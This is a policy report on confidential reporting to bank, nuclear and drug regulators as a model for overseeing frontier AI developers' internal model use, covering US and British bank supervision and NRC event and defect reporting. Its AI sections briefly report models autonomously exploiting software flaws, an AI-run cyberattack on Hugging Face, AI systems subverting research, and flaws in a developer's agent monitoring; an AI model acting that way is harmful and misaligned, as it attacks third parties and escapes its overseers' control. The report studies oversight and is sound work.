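# Confidential reporting to bank, nuclear and drug regulators as a model for AI development

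## What confidential reporting to a regulator is, and why it is proposed for AI research

Confidential reporting requires a company to give a government regulator information about its business that the public does not see, or does not see yet. Banks, nuclear plant operators and drug companies all work under some version of it. Several research groups and advocacy organisations now want something similar for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. California and New York have passed laws that partly establish such a system.

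The first argument for confidential reporting is that developers use their strongest models themselves for weeks or months before customers get them, so a regulator that monitors only products learns about them late. Anthropic opened an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff on February 24, 2026. It published the model's system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in tests, six weeks later, on April 7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before staff could use a model widely. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The strongest model covered by Anthropic's latest public risk report at the time was an older one, Claude Opus 4.6.

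The most concerning behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use, as Anthropic acknowledged and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) noted in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic then decided against a general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Government organisations tested it before the card came out, so some officials knew something about it. But a regulator whose powers began at a public launch could not have acted in March, and arguably not in April either.

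Outsiders cannot say with much confidence how typical six weeks is. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, estimate that the interval was roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and think it has shortened since, though companies often do not disclose it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, still describes the interval as lasting months, and calls undisclosed models a gap in federal policy.

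Outside checks tend to come shortly before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, and that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5. The US government's voluntary review receives a model up to 30 days before release, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, the developer's own staff may have relied on the model for some time.

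### Internal deployment and AI research automation

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not the public can use the model too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) use a narrower definition, which covers only systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company while also being on sale. The wider definition seems better for reporting, because under the narrow one, reports to the regulator would stop covering a model on the day of its release, even if the developer kept running a less restricted copy internally.

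Developers commonly keep less restricted "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers need these versions to see what a model can do without those safeguards. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has. Kwon and Casper's examples are reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code, launching training runs and directing other AI systems.

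Their main complaint about existing rules is that internal use of AI models generates almost no evidence for outsiders. A product on the market generates evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, since users complain, academics probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. When evidence of internal use does get out, it can come from the people harmed. For example, on July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

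AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. Next they run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that need watching for faults, and analyse the results. AI can do a little of this work, such as suggesting hypotheses when a researcher asks for them, or nearly all of it, with a team of AI agents doing everything from the idea to the analysis.

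Reporting proposals single out the use of AI to automate AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains why. Faster research could speed up every other dangerous capability, possibly faster than officials can revise safety standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so outsiders need more information just as fewer people are able to supply it. And the evidence on whether automated research will cause runaway acceleration or stall is held by companies that have commercial reasons to keep it private.

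It is still unclear how much automating AI development speeds up AI progress as a whole. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined their reasoning the following month and found good support for the claim that automation is advancing quickly, but much less clarity about its effect on overall progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August.

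Chan and colleagues want data that could settle such disagreements. They also want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or narrow it by supplying better checking tools. For confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, they suggest four measures:

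- how far developers use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process
- how developers divide their computing power among uses
- the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff

### The five parts of a reporting duty

A duty to report in any industry has to settle five things. ARI's blueprint is a convenient example because it settles all five, at least in outline.

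| Part | Question | ARI's proposed filings on AI research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What obliges the company to report? | The end of a quarter, or a material change in automation between quarterly filings |
| Content | What must the report contain? | Measures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power given to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human examined |
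| Deadline | How soon is it due? | Every quarter; within four business days of discovering a material change |
| Readers | Who may see it? | The regulator, under security controls; the public gets summaries on safety and oversight, plus aggregate reports |
| Consequences | What happens if it is false or missing? | Penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records; no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone |

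Much depends on details that look minor, such as what triggers a report. A calendar date is hard to dodge but may come too late, and a phrase like "material change" leaves the company to judge what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January, then adjusts daily through February and connects to new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, but if the company classed each change as minor, nothing has triggered a report. A power to demand documents does not solve this, because officials cannot ask about a model they have never heard of.

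A summary report is easy to write and read, but the regulator has to trust the company's description unless it can also see the test results behind it. It matters, too, when a deadline starts. ARI's four days run from discovery, which is fair to a company that could not have known, but means that a company with poor monitoring has less to report.

The reasons for keeping reports from the public are partly commercial and partly about safety. Charnock and colleagues point out that publishing a figure that shows a large shift of computing power towards internal research might push rivals to speed up their own. Delaney and colleagues would put a company's defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, since a published account could show people how to get around them. But confidentiality also means that fewer people can notice a mistake.

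A law can encourage companies to report bad news by punishing them for hiding it, but it weakens that incentive if it also punishes them for the bad news itself. If an honest report brings roughly the same trouble as discovery would, a company may as well stay silent and hope the problem isn't found. ARI's blueprint therefore rules out penalties for truthful disclosure alone, though it lets regulators use what they learn to tighten a developer's reporting obligations.

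### Reports, publication and inspection

Discussions of "transparency" often conflate three practices. A confidential report goes from the company to officials, who may be the only outsiders to read it. Academics, journalists, investors and competitors can check a published report against what they know, so companies tend to put less in it. In an inspection, officials choose which records to open and whom to question, so they depend less on the company's own account.

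Inspection can also reveal that a report had no basis. According to ARI's blueprint, government scientists who test a model can show that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners who review the developer's practices can show that the developer never ran the tests. A small private example suggests that outside reviewers can find problems a developer has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and, Charnock and colleagues report, found several new vulnerabilities.

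The older regimes combine the three practices in different proportions. Bank regulators supervise whether banks have enough capital and ready cash to survive losses and withdrawals, and whether their managers control the risks they take. "Supervision" in this sense means that the regulator has standing access to a firm's private information and discretion over how to act on it. ARI models its team of AI examiners on US Federal Reserve supervision. Nuclear regulators, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, license reactors and supervise how operators build, run and maintain them. Drug regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decide whether a company may test a new drug in people and later whether it may sell it. They also monitor the drug's safety once patients are taking it.

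Other fields could also serve as models for AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven safety-critical fields, including drugs and nuclear research but not banking, and judged dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides the closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm could spread. This report instead uses banks, reactors and drugs because in each of them a regulator has for decades received private information about an activity before the public could judge it, and the results are on record.

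### What each kind of evidence can establish

That record comes in several forms, which are useful for different questions. Statutes and regulations show what lawmakers intended. They state deadlines and penalties precisely and can be compared across industries, but a rule requiring complete reports is not evidence that the reports are complete.

Investigations of particular failures show what people actually did more reliably than surveys can, because investigators with legal powers can read internal emails, take testimony and work out who knew what and when. But a crack that an operator reports promptly and repairs does not lead to a long inquiry, so these cases leave out the times when reporting worked. They can show how a reporting system breaks down, but not how often it does or how many accidents it prevents.

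Statistical studies cover many firms or many reports at once, so they can give some indication of frequency. But they produce averages, which may hide the one firm that matters most. Counts of reports are also hard to interpret, since a rise can mean that more is going wrong or that people have become more candid about it. Where the reports are secret, researchers often have to rely on indirect evidence.

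Economic models start from assumptions about what a company wants and derive what it would do. In the simplest model, reporting a problem costs the company an amount *r*, while hiding it carries a probability *p* of being discovered and paying a penalty *F*. A company that cares only about money and does not mind risk reports when *r* is less than *p* × *F*. If reporting costs $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $100 million for reporting to be the less expensive choice. Such a model shows whether an incentive makes reporting more or less attractive, but it does not provide the value of *p*. It also leaves out employees with consciences and managers who never hear about the problem.

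The most direct evidence would come from AI development itself, but there is little of it. Chan and colleagues note that the existing data on research automation consist mainly of benchmark scores, which measure what models can do in a test, not what companies let them do. California's legal duties took effect in January 2026 and New York's take effect in January 2027, according to the law and policy forum Just Security. The oldest filings are therefore less than a year old, and the summaries of risk from internal use are confidential.

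## Bank rules: secret examinations and the duty to tell the supervisor

Bank supervision is much older than nuclear or drug regulation. New York introduced periodic checks of its banks in 1829 (Woods, 2026, *Clinical supervision*), and Congress created a national supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), during the Civil War. American supervisors still learn most of what they know by inspecting banks on site. British supervisors do that too, but their banks also have a general legal duty to volunteer anything the supervisor would reasonably expect to be told.

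### How examiners supervise a large US bank

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks (and some banks directly), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. A large banking group usually deals with all three.

Every quarter, a bank files a "call report" on its balance sheet and income, most of which is public. The largest banking groups also send the Federal Reserve confidential data, including daily figures on the cash they hold and expect to pay out. Banks must also report some events by a set deadline. For example, a bank has 36 hours to notify its regulator once it determines that it has had a serious computer-security incident.

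In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve until 2017, explains why filings are not enough. A regulator can measure the smoke from a factory but not a bank's risk of failure, so it has to regulate stand-ins, such as how much capital the bank holds against each type of loan, and banks adapt to those. Under the first international capital rules, a bank needed no capital against a promise to lend that lasted a year or less, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year. Regulators later required capital against all committed credit lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper but informally assure customers that they will honour them. Those lines appear in no formal report, so a regulator needs people inside the bank to find them.

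The agencies assign each of the larger banks its own team, which monitors it continuously. Suppose such a bank doubles its lending on office buildings in a year. The call report shows the new total. The team asks for loan files, questions the managers who approved the loans and finds that many property valuations predate a fall in office prices. It writes to the bank, describing the weakness as a "matter requiring attention". The bank answers with a plan and a timetable, and examiners return later to check that it has kept to them.

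The finding may also affect the bank's rating. Examiners generally rate a bank once a year on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bank with an overall score of 3 loses its "well managed" status, which a group needs to combine commercial and investment banking. Poor scores also raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums, and it may have to ask permission before changing its directors or senior managers. In this example the public would learn how much the bank had lent on offices, but not about the old valuations, the letter or the score.

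Most of these communications have no binding legal force, but banks usually comply, as Tarullo notes. One reason is that the same agencies approve mergers and new branches, so a bank in the middle of a merger has a strong reason to fix problems quickly. Another is that the agencies can use formal powers if a bank doesn't comply. The early OCC could do little to a reckless bank except close it, and only if the bank had also broken the law. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies power to remove bank officials and to order banks to stop unsafe practices. In 1978 it widened the removal powers and allowed the agencies to impose fines. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

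### Who owns the information

Confidential supervisory information is information that a bank regulator creates or obtains through supervision. The law forbids the bank and others to disclose it without permission. The Federal Reserve's definition appears in *§ 261.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers examination reports, confidential operating reports, supervisory assessments, requests for documents, letters between the regulator and the bank, and anything derived from them. It also covers material in the bank's own files, such as the part of a manager's memo that repeats an examiner's criticism.

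Documents that the bank prepared for its own business are the main exception, provided they reveal nothing of this kind. A proposal by the OCC (2026) gives the example of a business plan. The copy on the bank's computer is an ordinary company document, but the copy the bank gives to an examiner becomes confidential supervisory information.

The rules, all in the eCFR, treat the protected material as the government's property. Under section 261.20 of the Federal Reserve's rules, it "remains the property of the Board". Section 4.32 of the OCC's rules makes a broader category, "non-public OCC information", the property of the Comptroller. Part 309 of the FDIC's rules has a similar effect because it forbids people to pass on records that are exempt from freedom of information requests, including examination reports.

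The bank must keep this material secret too, whereas under ordinary commercial confidentiality a company asks the government to keep its secrets but remains free to publish them itself. According to the eCFR, a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve may show the material to its directors and staff, its affiliates, its lawyers and auditors, and contractors who have signed suitable agreements. Disclosure to anyone else generally requires permission. An employee who receives a subpoena for the material must inform the Federal Reserve's lawyers, appear as required and respectfully decline to answer. The employee may answer only if the Board agrees, or if a federal court orders it after giving the Board a chance to object.

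The usual justification for binding the bank to secrecy is the danger of a run. Depositors who learn that examiners have lowered a bank's rating may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can do more damage than the original weakness. A ban that applied only to officials probably would not work for long, because banks with good ratings would advertise them and customers would suspect that the others had done badly. A listed bank must still tell investors about bad loans, but it may not tell them what the examiners thought of those loans.

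Privileged documents need a separate rule. Suppose a bank's lawyers investigate whether its traders evaded sanctions and write a memo. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps that memo from people suing the bank, but showing it to an outsider, including a regulator, can waive the privilege. In 2006 Congress provided, in section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, that giving information to a banking agency in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege the bank may claim against anyone else. The bank can therefore show the memo to its examiner and still withhold it from the plaintiffs. The section does not settle whether an agency may demand privileged documents from a bank that refuses, which banks and regulators have long disputed.

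### Britain's open-ended duty to inform

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both impose an open-ended duty to inform, under which firms must tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The duty is not limited to a list of specified events.

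Principle 11 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses requires a firm to deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively, and to disclose appropriately "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 is almost identical.

"Reasonably expect notice" is an objective test. It depends on what a reasonable regulator would expect to hear, so a firm cannot defend its silence just by showing that it honestly thought the matter unimportant. The duty can apply even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a lawful plan to buy a competitor may call for notice because it would change the firm's risks. The duty also covers unregulated activities and takes account of the activities of other companies in the same group.

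Chapter 15 of the FCA's supervision manual (SUP 15) requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately if it has information reasonably suggesting that it may fail the conditions of its licence, suffer serious damage to its reputation, become unable to serve its customers properly or cause serious financial harm to other firms. This applies to events that may happen in the foreseeable future as well as those that have already happened. The accompanying guidance gives examples of what Principle 11 covers, including major restructurings, significant failures of systems or controls, and steps that would materially change the firm's capital. The FCA expects firms to discuss such matters with it early, before they commit themselves. The list is not exhaustive, so a firm may also have to report matters that are not on it.

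The broad duty to tell the supervisor has its roots in informal supervision. Until 1979 the Bank of England had no formal responsibility for supervising banks and relied on persuasion and personal relationships. Reportedly as few as six people worked directly on supervision in the 1970s. When Parliament gave it the job, the Bank tried to keep the old habit of frank conversation with executives, according to Woods, who was head of the PRA when he gave this account. He compares a supervisor to a doctor, who needs patients to mention symptoms before they become acute. Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7 make that sort of candour compulsory.

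An open-ended duty would help with the AI model that Kwon and Casper imagined, which changes a little every day without any single change counting as material. The developer would have to ask whether the regulator would expect to hear about the accumulated changes. But the "reasonably expect" standard is clearest when the regulator's expectations are already known. British financial firms can look to a manual, past cases and regular conversations with their supervisors. A new AI regulator would have little of this at first, and a developer could argue in good faith that it did not know what officials expected.

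### What happened to firms that kept quiet

The best-known British cases involve large, well-advised firms that did not tell the regulator something important. In September 2010 the Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of today's two regulators, fined Goldman Sachs International £17.5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had been investigating a mortgage investment sold by Goldman and Fabrice Tourre, a trader involved in it. Tourre had since moved to London, where the British regulator approved him to work. In 2009 the American investigators formally warned Goldman and Tourre that they planned to recommend charges. Several senior people in London knew about Tourre's warning, but nobody made sure the London compliance department knew. The British regulator found out when the Americans filed a public lawsuit in April 2010.

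The authority accepted that Goldman had not set out to hide anything. It fined the firm for lacking a reliable way to get the news from people who knew it to people who would have recognised that it had to be reported. In practice, a duty to disclose therefore also requires a firm to organise itself so that such information reaches the right people.

Prudential, a British insurer, made a more deliberate choice not to tell its regulator about a deal. In early 2010 it was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian business of the American insurer AIG, for about $35.5 billion. The purchase would have transformed the company and required an enormous sale of new shares. At a meeting on February 12, the regulator asked about Prudential's plans for growth in Asia and for raising capital, and Prudential did not mention the deal. The regulator learned of it on February 27, after the press did, and then had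 to assess it in a hurry. In March 2013 the regulator fined the group £30 million: £16 million for the insurance company's breach of Principle 11 and £14 million for the parent's breach of the listing rules. It also publicly censured the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam.

Prudential had worried about leaks, with some reason, since the news did leak, but the regulator did not accept that worry as a reason for keeping quiet. The case suggests that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to make companies talk. The regulator was bound by strict secrecy laws, and Prudential still judged that telling it would let too many people know.

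In February 2017 the PRA fined Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ £17.85 million, and a sister company in London £8.925 million, for failing to be open about an enforcement action by New York's financial regulator. The bank had settled that action, which also concerned misleading a regulator, for $315 million in November 2014. It had pressed its consultants to soften a report on its dealings with countries under sanctions.

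Similar duties now apply to senior managers personally. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance, and set his fine at about £1.1 million. In 2019 the FCA had asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied, in a letter Staley had approved, that the two men were not close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank. Emails from his former employer, JPMorgan, contradicted both statements.

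In all four cases the information came out another way: through an American lawsuit, a press leak, a New York settlement and another bank's email archive. So the cases show that British regulators will punish omissions they learn about, but provide little evidence of how many go undiscovered. The corporate fines were small for firms of this size, though a public reprimand or a ban probably matters more to the executives who decide what to report.

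### The case against secret discretion

Bank supervisors combine secrecy with a great deal of discretion, and critics object to the combination. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) trace this combination through more than 160 years of federal supervision and reject the common view that supervisors simply check whether banks obey the rules. In 1954 the Federal Reserve's list of supervisory tasks included requiring managers to correct unsound conditions, advising small banks and approving mergers. By 2016 its description was mostly about monitoring and compliance, although supervisors had gained more responsibilities since 1954. They argue that officials repeatedly decide how much risk a bank may take, within rules that Congress left deliberately vague, and that outsiders rarely see these decisions.

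Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in 2020 that such power "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". On this view, citizens and companies should be able to predict how officials will use their authority, and to challenge them. Parts of the banking industry go further, arguing that some supervisory demands are unlawful because agencies impose them without the public process required for new rules. Tarullo had earlier answered, in Conti-Brown and Vanatta's summary, that Congress has repeatedly authorised supervision, and that banks differ too much, and deal with their supervisors too continuously, for ordinary administrative law to fit well. Conti-Brown and Vanatta add that removing supervisors' discretion might remove most of what distinguishes supervision from regulation.

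Quarles and the banks mainly fear officials who demand too much, but secrecy can just as easily protect officials who demand too little. Woods sees an unusually high risk that supervisors will come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise, known as capture, because supervisors and firms work so closely and both want the bank to be healthy. An outsider who never sees an examiner's letters cannot tell whether a lenient examiner is being patient or has been captured.

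Tarullo worries more about supervisors' competence. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so supervision tends to look inadequate when a bank fails and acceptable otherwise. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate each bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, but most of those banks were small. The public got its first real look at how larger banks are supervised after Silicon Valley Bank and two others failed in 2023, and that look covered only the banks that failed.

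The problem exists inside the agencies too. Senior officials find it hard to judge whether a team has understood a complicated bank, so they set procedures that they can check. Examiners then have reason to concentrate on the procedures and less on the judgement they are there to exercise. Tarullo concludes that supervision is prone to periodic serious failure even under leaders who believe in it, which is more troubling than the familiar claim that supervision weakens under an administration that dislikes it.

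Defenders of secrecy reply that examiners and banks would be less candid without it. The OCC sets out the argument in a proposal that would loosen its own secrecy rules. If criticism could easily become public, examiners would soften it for fear of starting a run, and banks would hesitate to share anything that might look bad. Both effects are plausible, and the fear of a run seems especially strong for banks, because few other businesses can fail within days of losing the public's confidence. The argument supports keeping current criticism of a functioning bank secret, but it gives much less support to keeping the file closed decades later, or to stopping a bank from showing its own examination report to a prospective merger partner under a confidentiality agreement.

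### The changes of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to relax some of the secrecy while also cutting back supervision. The FDIC published a proposal on June 30, 2026, and the OCC followed on August 5. Both proposals would let banks share confidential supervisory information without asking first in more situations, such as with merger partners, candidates for top jobs and technology companies that help them serve customers. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) describes the FDIC's changes as its first significant update in 30 years. Most outside recipients would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the FDIC's version would let the agency enforce them in court.

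The OCC would also narrow its claim of ownership and delete a reference to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure that it thinks has deterred banks from lawful sharing. The public would gain mainly from access to old records, because both agencies would generally stop withholding supervisory material after 25 years. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have left and the criticisms no longer apply. Historians would benefit considerably, but depositors, investors and members of Congress who want to know how well supervisors are doing their job today would gain rather little, since nearly all the new sharing is between a bank and its business partners.

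Examiners now have less room to criticise banks. The Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%, and the following month it published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The OCC and FDIC finalised similar standards on August 27, 2026, which also limit how far back examiners may look, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the agencies want fewer warnings about process and documentation. The higher threshold leaves banks more responsible for managing smaller risks, according to *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026). Regulators also plan to rein in the confidential ratings, and Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports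 that banks want them to consider dropping the management score.

The narrower focus has some merit. Tarullo himself complains that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors concentrated on how the bank managed its cash risk and gave too little attention to how bad its position had become. But poor management often shows up before the losses do, and an examiner who must wait for a material financial risk may be unable to act until the problem is expensive. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap the new limits, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports.

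Regulators have also had to consider whether they can protect the information they collect. In July 2026 the three agencies said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data and make more use of alternatives such as reading it at the bank. They will notify banks of data compromises within 72 hours (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Reading data at the bank reduces what could be stolen from the government, but it leaves officials with fewer records of their own if they later need to prove what the bank showed them.

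## Nuclear rules: reports of events and defects against a clock

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly specifies which events nuclear plants must report, and sets a deadline for each, whereas British banks have to work out for themselves what their supervisor would want to know. The main NRC rules are in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.72 requires telephone calls within hours, section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days, and part 21 covers defective parts and services, including those that have not yet caused trouble. The public can read most of these reports, unlike in banking.

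### Telephone calls within one, four or eight hours

The NRC adopted its first rule on immediate notification in February 1980, eleven months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The rule gave plants one hour to report any of 12 types of serious event, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Later revisions separated emergencies from lesser events, which they sorted by urgency.

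The table slightly simplifies the current text, which is in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. "Operating limits" here means the plant's technical specifications, the part of its licence that sets the conditions under which the reactor may run.

| Deadline | What the plant must report by telephone |
|---|---|
| One hour | Declaration of an emergency; a deliberate departure from the operating limits to protect the public in an emergency |
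| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned trip (rapid shutdown) of a running reactor; an event that sends emergency cooling water into the reactor, or should have; a safety or environmental matter on which the plant plans a press release or informs another agency |
| Eight hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its safety barriers; a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly degrades safety; an unplanned start of certain safety systems, such as emergency diesel generators; a condition that could have prevented a vital safety function; transport of a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of emergency monitoring or communications |

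The "could have prevented" trigger covers near misses. A plant must report a condition that could have stopped it from shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat, controlling radioactive releases or limiting an accident, even if nobody needed the equipment at the time. The failure of a single pump does not have to be reported if another pump in the same system was ready to do the job. Without that exception, plants would have to report many ordinary breakdowns.

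The first call may be incomplete, since operators often don't know what has gone wrong. While the event continues, they must immediately report any worsening, the results of their own assessments and any "plant behavior that is not understood". They must also keep the line open if the NRC asks.

In January 2015, for example, a storm cut off the outside electricity supply to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, and the reactor tripped. Plants must report a trip of a running reactor within four hours, and Pilgrim notified the NRC. About ten hours later it sent a second notification because the plant had not responded as it should and some equipment for limiting the consequences had failed. Conditions never met the criteria for activating the emergency plan, but the agency's incident response centre began monitoring the plant, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements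 for Nonemergency Events* (2021).

### The written report within 60 days

Most of these events also require a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovery. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* also requires a report for some events that do not require a call, such as operating outside the plant's limits or a single cause disabling two supposedly independent backups. Events discovered more than three years after they happened are generally exempt.

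The report must let a reader who knows nuclear plants, but not this particular one, understand the complete event. It describes the plant's condition beforehand, what happened and when, the cause of each failure as far as the plant knows it, and what the plant will do to stop it happening again. It also gives:

- the manufacturer and model of every component that failed, so that other plants can check whether they own the same one
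- the backup equipment that could have done the failed equipment's job, which indicates how close the plant came to something worse
- any similar events at the plant that the operator knows of
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions

The 60-day deadline is a compromise between speed and detail. When two members of the public suggested 30 days, the NRC answered that a shorter deadline might leave it with less information about root causes.

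Pilgrim's written report was therefore due by the end of March 2015. The NRC also sent a special inspection team. One of the reactor's pressure relief valves had failed to open after the storm, and the inspectors found that a similar valve had failed after another storm, in February 2013. The plant's owner, Entergy, had not recognised the earlier failure, so the 60-day period for reporting it had never begun.

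### Defects, suppliers and part 21

The NRC receives event reports about things that have happened. It also receives defect reports about flaws in a component or service that could create a serious safety hazard, whether or not anything has happened. Congress created the duty to report defects in 1974, and part 21 implements it.

The eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* applies the duty not only to companies that run reactors but also to firms that design or build plants or supply "basic components", meaning equipment needed to keep coolant in the reactor, shut the reactor down or limit an accident. Safety-related design, testing and consulting also count. Individual directors and responsible officers have the legal duty to notify, and purchase contracts must state when part 21 applies, so a supplier can't easily claim it didn't know.

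Suppliers of ordinary commercial goods are exempt from reporting under part 21. A manufacturer may sell the same relay to a food factory and a nuclear plant without knowing how either uses it. Whoever tests the relay and approves it for a safety role in the nuclear plant takes on the reporting duty instead. Operating plants can satisfy part 21 through their event reports, so they do not have to report the same defect twice.

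A "substantial safety hazard" is a loss of safety function large enough to cause "a major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". Many departures from a contract's specifications come nowhere near that. Part 21 therefore gives companies time to evaluate them. Suppose a pump manufacturer finds that some of its bolts are softer than the contract allows:

1. An engineer completes a document recording the problem. Part 21 treats this as "discovery", and the company then has 60 days to decide whether the soft bolts could create a substantial safety hazard.
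2. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by day 60, saying when it will finish. If it concludes that it lacks the expertise to decide, it must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate the bolts themselves.
3. If the company finds a defect, it must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of completing the evaluation.
4. The director or officer must notify the NRC by fax or telephone within two days of hearing, and in writing within 30 days of hearing. The written notice covers the hazard, the number and location of the affected pumps, and the planned correction.

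A company that uses all the time available would first tell the NRC about the defect roughly 69 days after discovery and send the written notice after about 97. The rules date "discovery" from the completion of a document, so a worker may have seen the soft bolts weeks before the clock starts. ARI's four-day deadline for AI developers would have the same weakness unless the law defined discovery more strictly.

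To limit the slack, part 21 requires companies to keep their evaluations for at least five years and open the relevant records to NRC inspectors. A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations of most of part 21 are crimes. The rules for plants under construction also require reports of any significant breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect, even if it did not, according to the eCFR.

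A defect report warns other plants quickly, but part 21 does not itself order every plant with the same part to repair it. After a pin broke inside a large valve at Browns Ferry in Alabama, the supplier, Flowserve, sent the NRC a defect report in February 2013. The evaluation suggested that the manufacturer had not tightened a joint enough, which left the pin carrying more load than it could bear. Other plants had valves of the same design, so the report gave them a reason to check. In February 2017, a valve of that design came apart internally at LaSalle in Illinois and blocked the path for emergency cooling water. Workers found the failure while the reactor was shut down for refuelling. The NRC then issued a notice to the whole industry.

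### Accuracy, misconduct and resident inspectors

Section 50.9 requires the information that a plant gives the NRC, and the records it must keep, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An honest mistake can therefore be a violation.

The same section contains a duty similar to Britain's open-ended duty to inform, but much weaker. A plant must tell the NRC within two working days about information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety, if no other rule requires a report. The plant violates this duty only if it recognised the significance and did not report it, whereas under the British test failing to recognise the significance is no defence.

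Section 50.5 forbids individual employees, contractors and suppliers from giving the NRC or a plant information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate, and the NRC can bar offenders from nuclear work. The best-known breach of the accuracy rules was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the operator gave the NRC false assurances about a corroding reactor lid.

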